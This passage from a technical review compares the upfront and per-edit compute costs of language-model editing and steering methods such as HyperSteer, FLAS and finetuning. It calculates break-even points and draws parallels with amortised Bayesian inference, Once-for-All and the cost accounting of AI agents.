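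The timings do not include the tuning needed to find the layers and settings, which Li and colleagues varied across combinations of model and dataset. The hypernetwork also needs a training set of facts with rephrasings and unrelated questions. The test facts were of the same kind as the training facts, so an operator making a different kind of edit might have to build a new training set.

Since then, *HiEdit* (2026) has added a second trained network to RLEdit, which increases the training needed before the first edit, while *UltraEdit* (2025) has eliminated the editor's training.

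### Poorly tuned finetuning baselines

The 17.1% for finetuning in the table may be a poor measure of what finetuning can do. Li and colleagues took their finetuning settings from a 2021 paper, and two papers from 2025 argue that researchers in this field have generally been finetuning badly.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, blame finetuning's poor editing results on the order of training. Editing researchers usually trained on one fact until the model had learned it and then moved on to the next, so later facts could overwrite earlier ones. Ordinary finetuning goes through the whole dataset several times in small mixed batches, and returning to this procedure made finetuning much more effective at editing. Researchers had also copied poor choices of which weights to train from earlier papers. With both problems fixed, finetuning sustained 100,000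 edits, ten times as many as in previous practice, and worked on models with up to 72 billion parameters without harming their general abilities.

*Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about edits made of free text instead of single facts. Its tuned version of finetuning beat every specialised method in all but one comparison, and the paper suggests that poor settings may explain finetuning's earlier failures.

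These results weaken the case for any editor that needs a lot of computation upfront. RLEdit takes less total time than finetuning after at most about 5,300 edits, but if finetuning makes equally good edits, an operator with fewer edits than that may have no reason to train a hypernetwork. Comparisons that used a weak baseline need to be rerun, and the baseline's total computation should include its tuning.

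Finetuning in mixed batches requires all the facts to be available together, so it takes longer when edits arrive over time. Suppose 10,000 edits arrive in 100 equal batches, and the operator retrains on all the facts so far whenever a batch arrives. The 29 minutes that Meng and colleagues measured for a single run then grow to about 24 hours in total. Training on each new batch alone avoids the extra time, but it may overwrite older edits. A report should therefore state whether the edits arrived together or in sequence.

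### HyperSteer's compute curve

Among steering methods, the hypernetwork HyperSteer has the clearest measurement of how upfront training compute spreads over many edits. Sun and colleagues compared this compute with that of ReFT-r1, which trains each vector separately.

ReFT-r1's loss on ten concepts, averaged over five random seeds, was the target for HyperSteer. Each HyperSteer run trained on a set of 10 to 16,000 concepts that included those ten, and stopped when it reached that loss. HyperSteer's compute per concept fell as the set grew, while ReFT-r1's stayed flat at about 666 trillion FLOPs. The values below come from the fitted formula given earlier.

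| Training concepts | FLOPs per concept (trillions) | Total FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,558 | $1.6\times10^{16}$ |
| 284 | 666 | $1.9\times10^{17}$ |
| 1,000 | 138 | $1.4\times10^{17}$ |
| 16,000 | 88 | $1.4\times10^{18}$ |

The two methods need the same compute at about 284 concepts. Most of the saving is reached by 1,000 concepts, and after that total compute grows almost in proportion to the number of concepts. According to the formula, training on 1,000 concepts takes less total compute than training on 284. More varied data might help the network reach the target sooner, but the drop could also be an artifact of fitting a simple formula to a few runs.

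The crossing at 284 applies only if the operator wants edits for exactly the concepts in the training set. If the operator trains on all 16,000 concepts and then makes other edits, the earlier break-even number of about 2,100 applies.

Even that number may be too low, because the curve shows the compute needed to match ReFT-r1, and the published HyperSteer scores are higher than ReFT-r1's. ReFT-r1 processes 432 examples per vector (144 examples, three times each), or about 1.5 trillion FLOPs per example. At that rate, 88 trillion FLOPs cover 57 examples, less than one pass over the 72 that HyperSteer has for each concept. The published models trained for three passes, which over 16,000 concepts would take at least as much compute as 8,000 ReFT-r1 vectors. But the extra passes may be unnecessary, since in a small test on ten concepts, HyperSteer scored about the same after a single pass as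 the final model did (0.733 on training concepts and 0.623 on new ones). One pass would lower the break-even number to about 2,700.

Sun and colleagues' compute figures also leave out the cost of the training text. At the earlier estimate of $0.006 per concept, text for 16,000 concepts costs about $96, probably more than the GPU time. The concept descriptions came from the labels of Gemma Scope's SAEs, so HyperSteer benefited from a dictionary others had built. A language model could probably write similar descriptions cheaply, so HyperSteer doesn't depend on SAEs.

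On the smaller Gemma 2 model, HyperSteer scored 0.742 on concepts from its training set, where prompting scored 0.731. On concepts held out of training, it scored 0.608 and prompting scored 0.762. The abstract describes HyperSteer as on par with prompting, which on this model is true only for the training concepts. Held-out concepts matter more to an operator, because the reason to train a hypernetwork is to make edits that nobody listed in advance.

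The weaker version of HyperSteer, whose vectors the operator can reuse across prompts, scored 0.373 on held-out concepts with the smaller model and 0.633 with the larger one. The larger model's score is about the same as with ReFT-r1 (0.630), which trains on each concept. For an edit that will be used many times, the weaker version may be a better choice than the strongest one, which runs the hypernetwork again for every prompt.

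### FLAS: a smaller network that runs at every token

*Beyond Steering Vector* introduces FLAS (flow-based activation steering), which replaces the single addition of a steering vector with several small moves. A network looks at the current activation $h$ and the concept description $c$ and computes a direction $v$. The activation moves a short way in that direction, and the network then computes a new direction from the new position. With $S$ steps and a total strength $T$, each move is

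$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{S}\,v\!\left(h_k,\ \frac{kT}{S},\ c\right).$$

The standard version takes three steps, and the path can bend and differ from token to token. With one step, the score on the smaller model fell from 1.015 to 0.837, still above the score for prompting.

FLAS uses the same strength, $T = 2$, for every concept, so it doesn't need to search for a steering factor. That search was the largest item in the earlier cost estimate for ReFT-r1 ($0.023 out of $0.037). Once the network exists, each edit requires only a written description and a check of the result.

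An appendix divides the cost of steering into one-time training, setup for each concept and overhead for each token, which correspond to the upfront, per-edit and running costs. Few editing papers separate these so clearly. For FLAS, the setup is one pass of the description through two layers of the base model, and the overhead for each token is considerable. The table gives held-out AxBench scores and the extra time for a 128-token reply, calculated from the paper's measurements on one A100 GPU.

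| Method | Score, 2B model | Score, 9B model | Extra time, 2B | Extra time, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 | not measured | not measured |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 | 4% | 3% |
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 | 52% | 39% |

For the smaller model, the network has about 98 million parameters and runs three times per token, so it should add only about 11% to the computation. The measured slowdown is much larger because the GPU was processing one request at a time with unoptimised code. The FLAS researchers expect optimisation to reduce the per-token overhead to 25–30% on the smaller model. An operator should measure the slowdown on a busy server before relying on any of these figures.

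FLAS's 11% running overhead adds about $2.9\times10^{11}$ FLOPs to a 500-token request. After about 2,300 such requests with the same edit, the added compute exceeds what the operator saved by not training a ReFT-r1 vector. For edits used more often than that, FLAS takes more compute in total, and the reason to choose it is its score, which is about twice as high as ReFT-r1's.

The FLAS paper lists one-time training as a cost but doesn't give the FLOPs or GPU-hours. Its settings imply a rough upper limit of 80,000 steps of 32 examples, or 2.56 million examples. ReFT-r1, which uses 432 examples per vector, could train about 5,900 vectors with that many. The paper stresses that FLAS has about one twenty-seventh as many trainable parameters as HyperSteer on the smaller model, but FLAS's training compute is probably not nearly that much smaller, because both methods use most of their compute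 to run examples through the base model.

The upfront work also depends on the number of training concepts. On the smaller model, FLAS overtook prompting in score somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts, and its score was still rising at 16,000. An operator who only needs to match prompting could therefore collect much less data. However, each base model needs its own network. Moving FLAS to Qwen3 4B required training again for up to 60,000 steps, and the held-out score was 0.960.

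The claim that FLAS consistently outperforms prompting is well supported on the 2B model, where the lead is 0.253. On the 9B model, the lead is only 0.022, and the two scores come from different tests. AxBench's list of held-out concepts isn't public, so the FLAS paper tests 100 concepts from its own selection but takes the prompting scores from earlier papers. It also allows replies of up to 256 tokens, twice AxBench's usual limit. The paper estimates that on the 2B model, the choice of 100 concepts alone can shift the average by 0.038. FLAS and prompting are therefore too close to rank on the 9B model. The latency measurements also leave out prompting, even though it is the strongest rival. The paper notes that prompting has a hidden setup cost, because GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt for each concept, but that costs less than a tenth of a cent. An operator with a 9B model would pay for as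 much training as thousands of vectors require and get slower replies to every request, with no clear gain in quality over a prompt.

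## How other fields compare train-once and run-each-time methods

Statisticians, designers of image-recognition networks and evaluators of AI agents also have to choose between doing a lot of work once and doing some work each time. Some of them have measured both amounts of work more carefully than model-editing researchers have.

### Bayesian inference

A Bayesian analysis starts from a model of how unknown parameters produce data and computes the posterior, the probability distribution of the parameters given the data. The standard method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), takes a long random walk through possible parameter values and visits the more likely ones more often. The analyst has to run it from scratch for every dataset.

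Amortised inference trains a neural network instead. The analyst simulates many datasets from known parameters, and the network learns to map a dataset to its posterior, which then takes a fraction of a second for each new dataset. Simulation and training correspond to the upfront training of an SAE or a hypernetwork such as HyperSteer, and processing a new dataset corresponds to making an edit.

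*Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (Bürkner, Scholz and Radev, 2022) defines the break-even point as the number of observed datasets after which a train-once method, with its training time included, matches a run-each-time method in effective sample size per unit of time. Successive MCMC draws resemble each other, so 4,000 of them may contain only as much information as 1,000 independent draws, which makes the effective sample size 1,000. The definition therefore compares the time that each method takes to produce the same amount of information.

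According to Bürkner and colleagues, a network can break even after five datasets or fewer against approximate Bayesian computation, an older method that keeps the parameter values whose simulated data resemble the real data. Between two neural methods, breaking even can take dozens of datasets. They also warn that a skilfully hand-tuned method may have the fastest final run but still take longer overall because of earlier failed runs.

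*From Mice to Trains* (Jedhoff, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) gives enough figures to calculate a break-even point for one case. The data were graphs, meaning sets of nodes joined by links. Each node belonged to one of two groups, and the task was to estimate the probability of a link between two nodes in the first group, two in the second, and two from different groups. Training a network on 480,000 simulated graphs took 38.85 minutes, after which it needed 0.92 seconds for 500 test graphs. MCMC took 33.43 minutes for the same 500, or about 4 seconds each. Dividing the 2,331 seconds of training by the 4 seconds saved on each graph gives a break-even point of about 580 graphs.

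For the 500 graphs in the test, MCMC was five minutes faster in total. The network's speed is a big advantage only to someone who expects more graphs. The break-even number also leaves out the time spent choosing a network. Jedhoff and colleagues had compared twelve designs on a harder version of the task and used one of the best for this test. An analyst who had to train twelve networks of this size to find a good one would break even only after about 7,000 graphs.

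The two methods gave similar estimates of the three probabilities, with similar uncertainty, but only MCMC was well calibrated for the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the sampled parameters. An analyst who needs the log-likelihood therefore has a reason to prefer MCMC, regardless of the number of graphs.

The break-even number also falls as each job gets bigger. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-conquer*, trained a network in 28.33 minutes to fit a standard psychological model of quick decisions. For an experiment with four conditions, MCMC took 7.5 seconds per dataset with 100 trials per condition and 39.28 seconds with 500. The network's time was negligible at both sizes, so it broke even after about 227 small datasets or 43 large ones. In model editing, a bigger job would be a larger language model or an edit that needs more examples.

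A network trained for four conditions can't analyse an experiment with five, much as a new language model needs a new dictionary. *Divide-and-conquer* trained one network on pairs of conditions, split each experiment into pairs, and combined the results. This network took 20 minutes to train and worked for both tested designs, while training a separate network for each design took about 68 minutes in total. The shared network was somewhat less accurate, especially with few trials. The method relies on the statistical model's assumption that trials are independent, which lets the analyst multiply the evidence from separate pairs, but model edits aren't guaranteed to be independent.

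### Trying the trained network first

An analyst doesn't have to use one method for every dataset. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, put each dataset through up to three steps:

1. The trained network draws 2,000 samples. The analyst accepts them unless the dataset looks unusual, meaning that its summary statistics lie further from the training average than those of 95% of the training datasets.
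2. If the dataset looks unusual, the analyst corrects the samples by giving each one a weight. For data $y$ and a sample $\theta$, the weight is
$$w = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{q(\theta \mid y)},$$
where the numerator is proportional to the true posterior and $q$ is the density that the network assigned. If a few huge weights dominate, the network's answer was too poor to correct.
3. The analyst runs MCMC on the datasets that remain, starting from the network's samples.

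The table shows how many datasets each step completed in four applications. The total times include training and failed attempts, and the last column gives the estimated time for running MCMC on all the datasets.

| Application | Datasets | Network alone | With weights | MCMC | Total time | MCMC for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 15 min | 85 min |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 5 min | 688 min |
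| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 37 min | 2,217 min |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 659 min | 11,594 min |

If the same shares of datasets passed each check in a smaller collection, the workflow would break even with MCMC after about 12 datasets for the yes-or-no outcomes and 116 for the human decisions, with the other two in between.

The few hard cases took most of the remaining time. Only 675 of the 15,000 human-decision datasets reached the third step, but they took 526 of the 659 minutes, so an average over the easy cases would have missed most of the time spent. Of those 675, 121 still had no acceptable answer at the end. The share of easy cases also depends on how well the training data match the cases the method is later used on. For the extreme values, Li and colleagues deliberately drew the test data from a wider range than the training data,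 and only 52% passed the first check. An SAE tested on the labels of its own latents has an advantage because the test concepts match what it has already learned.

The first check is strict and rejects about 5% of ordinary datasets. These false alarms matter little because the second step is fast. For the yes-or-no outcomes, it took 0.06 seconds per accepted dataset, compared with about 4 seconds for MCMC.

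An operator could use a dictionary in the same way, by searching for a latent first and training a steering vector only if the search fails. The saving depends on how early the operator recognises a bad latent. By the earlier estimates for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, an SAE edit costs $0.027 and a ReFT-r1 edit $0.037. If the operator recognises a bad latent only after paying for the whole search for a steering factor, more than 73% of searches must succeed to save money, even with a free dictionary. Checking the latents' output scores first would make some of those failures almost free, but each success would still save only one cent. The hybrid workflow is much more valuable to a statistician, because MCMC took about 2,000 times as long as the trained network for each of Jedhoff and colleagues' graphs.

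Rejected samples were sometimes still useful. In two of the four applications, MCMC needed fewer warm-up steps when it started from the network's samples than when it started at random. An operator might likewise start training a steering vector from the direction of the nearest latent. On a small model this would save little, since training accounts for only $0.004 of the $0.037.

### One network for many devices

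An image-recognition network that suits a new phone may be too slow for an old one, so a developer may want a different network for each device. The usual methods design and train each network separately. *Once-for-All* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2019) instead trains one large network that contains more than $10^{19}$ smaller ones, all sharing its weights. It trains the full-size network first, then finetunes it in stages so that smaller and smaller parts also work alone. For a new device, the developer uses a table of the device's speeds and a model that predicts accuracy to pick a part, without any more training.

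Their table gives the GPU-hours for each method as a formula in $N$, the number of devices, but lists totals only for 40 devices. The version below adds totals for five devices.

| Method | GPU-hours | 5 devices | 40 devices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MnasNet | 40,000N | 200,000 | 1,600,000 | 74.0% |
| ProxylessNAS | 500N | 2,500 | 20,000 | 74.6% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 180N | 900 | 7,200 | 75.2% |
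| Once-for-All | 1,240 | 1,240 | 1,240 | 76.0% |
| Once-for-All, finetuned for each device | 1,240 + 75N | 1,615 | 4,240 | 76.9% |

Once-for-All takes less compute than MnasNet from the first device and less than ProxylessNAS from the third. Against MobileNetV3-Large, it breaks even at about seven devices, or twelve if the developer finetunes for each one. Cai and colleagues emphasise that Once-for-All's carbon emissions are 1,300 times lower than MnasNet's for 40 devices, but the reduction in GPU-hours against MobileNetV3-Large is only about sixfold. Both ratios grow in proportion to the number of devices, so neither means much without that number. Formulas for total compute are more useful, and an editing paper could easily print them because they need only each method's upfront and per-edit compute.

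The entry for MobileNetV3-Large could be too low or too high. It omits the compute used to design the network, but it also counts 180 GPU-hours for every device, and a developer who is happy with the same network on all 40 would train it only once. $N$ should count only the devices that need their own network, just as in model editing it should count only the edits that somebody wants.

The upfront training also improved quality. Once-for-All was 0.8 points more accurate than MobileNetV3-Large at the same speed, and networks with the chosen designs did worse when Cai and colleagues trained them from scratch. The main difficulty in judging an SAE is that its edits scored lower in AxBench than those of most methods that need less compute, and Once-for-All doesn't have this problem. But more upfront training doesn't guarantee better quality. When Cai and colleagues skipped the staged training,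 they used the same number of GPU-hours and got 72.4%, less than any other method in the table.

### Finetuning against examples in the prompt

In-context learning means putting solved examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. It needs no training, but the model has to process the examples again for every query. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) compares it with a finetuning method called T-Few. T-Few leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns vectors that multiply the model's activations. It is closely related to steering vectors, which are added to the activations instead.

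Training T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, on one task with T-Few takes 1,000 steps of eight examples, or about $2.7\times10^{16}$ FLOPs. This took half an hour on one A100 GPU and cost about $2. Each query then takes $1.1\times10^{12}$ FLOPs, compared with $1.4\times10^{15}$ for a query to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a typical 41 examples in the prompt. Training therefore uses about as much compute as 20 GPT-3 queries. T-Few was also more accurate, at 72.4% compared with 66.6% for GPT-3.

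The figure of 20 depends heavily on the choice of GPT-3, which has 16 times as many parameters as T0. The next table repeats the calculation for other models that Liu and colleagues tested, and for a server that caches the examples.

| Model with examples in the prompt | Accuracy | FLOPs per query | Queries to repay the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 66.6% | $1.4\times10^{15}$ | 19 |
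| The same, with caching | 66.6% | $3.6\times10^{13}$ | 770 |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 60.3% | $1.0\times10^{14}$ | 270 |
| The same, with caching | 60.3% | $2.7\times10^{12}$ | 17,000 |
| T5+LM, 11 billion parameters | 49.6% | $4.5\times10^{13}$ | 620 |

T5+LM is the best match because T0 is a further-trained version of it, and using it for the comparison raises the break-even number of queries about thirtyfold. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that caching cuts the computation for a prompted query by a factor of about 41, but they don't calculate how this changes the break-even number. In an extreme case with 32 long examples, caching for GPT-3 would also take more than 144 GB of memory.

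Most of the saving in computation came from using T0 instead of GPT-3, not from finetuning. With no examples and no extra training, T0 scored 66.9%, which matched the largest GPT-3 with about a thousandth of the computation per query. Finetuning added the last 5.5 points. An editing study that compared a steering vector on a small model with a prompt on a large one would also mix up the effect of the method with the effect of the model, so every method should edit the same model.

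The training figure also omits pretraining. Before finetuning on any task, Liu and colleagues trained the new vectors on a general mixture of tasks for 100,000 steps of 16 examples each, which is 200 times as many examples as one task uses. If the examples are of similar length, this pretraining takes about $5.4\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, as much as 3,800 uncached queries to the largest GPT-3. Many tasks can share this upfront computation, and it belongs in its own row of the table. Without it, accuracy on T0 was 1.6 points lower, so an operator with few tasks might reasonably skip it.

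Their approach to tuning is a better example for editing studies to follow. They chose the settings on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of T0 and used them unchanged for every task. Each task therefore requires only one training run, with no additional search for good settings.

### Fixed and variable costs of AI agents

*AI Agents That Matter* divides the cost of an agent into a fixed part, for choosing its prompt and settings, and a variable part, which depends on the number of tokens in each run. Its main experiment increased the fixed cost to reduce the variable cost. The agents had to find the several Wikipedia pages needed to answer each question. DSPy, a tool that selects examples for prompts, made the agents more accurate but also more expensive to run, because it added up to eight examples to each prompt. The researchers changed its search to look for prompts that were both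 accurate and short. This cut the variable cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama 3 70B, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the extra cost of the search after 1,350 questions.

The same search would make prompting more competitive in a comparison of editing methods. Without caching, halving a prompt's length doubles the number of uses a steering vector needs to break even with it, if the shorter prompt works as well as the original.

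The paper also tested a simple form of the hybrid workflow on programming problems, trying a cheap model first and moving to a more expensive one only when the code failed the example tests. This was more accurate than an elaborate debugging agent, LDB, running on GPT-3.5, and cost less than half as much. Another elaborate agent, LATS, cost over 50 times as much as repeatedly asking GPT-4 with slightly more randomness each time, but was not significantly more accurate. The papers that introduced these agents had not tested such simple alternatives. Casper makes a similar complaint about SAE demonstrations.

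*AI Agents That Matter* recommends measuring cost in compute for researchers, because prices change, and in money for buyers, because they care about price. A substitute for price can mislead buyers. In June 2024, one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although a chart from Mixtral's developer that used the number of active parameters to represent cost showed them as about equal.

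Some of the same researchers have since built a public leaderboard that applies these ideas on a larger scale. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. The leaderboard plots accuracy against both dollars and tokens. It stores prices separately from token counts, so anyone can update the dollar figures without running the agents again. On one science benchmark, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27%, but GPT-5 cost about five times as much.

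An editing leaderboard could work the same way, but it would need another column for upfront costs, because the agent leaderboard measures only the cost of running an agent, not of designing it. Publishing the raw records would also help catch errors. Kapoor and colleagues released logs of 2.5 billion tokens. When they inspected the logs with the help of a language model, they found that one agent design had access to leaked test data, and they had to drop its results after spending a significant amount on running it.

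### Where the parallels break down

A trained network and MCMC both compute the same posterior, which is determined by the model and the data. An analyst with enough time can get as close to it as necessary. Statisticians can therefore use effective sample size per second as a single measure, and Li and colleagues could check a network's samples against a formula. Model editing has no formula for the correct reply, so an operator has to generate text and have someone judge it.

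The methods in the other fields also have few side effects to compare. A poor posterior for one dataset doesn't affect the results for other datasets, and one phone's network doesn't affect another's. But edits to the same model can interfere with each other, as MEND's did, and even a single edit can make unrelated answers worse.

The two fields also differ in their training data. A statistician can simulate any number of datasets with known true parameters, and can test the network on fresh ones before using it. Nobody has a simulator that produces edit requests with their correct results.

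Demand in these fields is also usually much higher, relative to the break-even number, than in model editing. The human-decision data came from 15,000 participants, over 100 times as many as the hybrid workflow needed to break even. In model editing, an SAE on the larger Gemma 2 model needs about 65,000 edits to break even with ReFT-r1, but each AxBench task has only 500 concepts.
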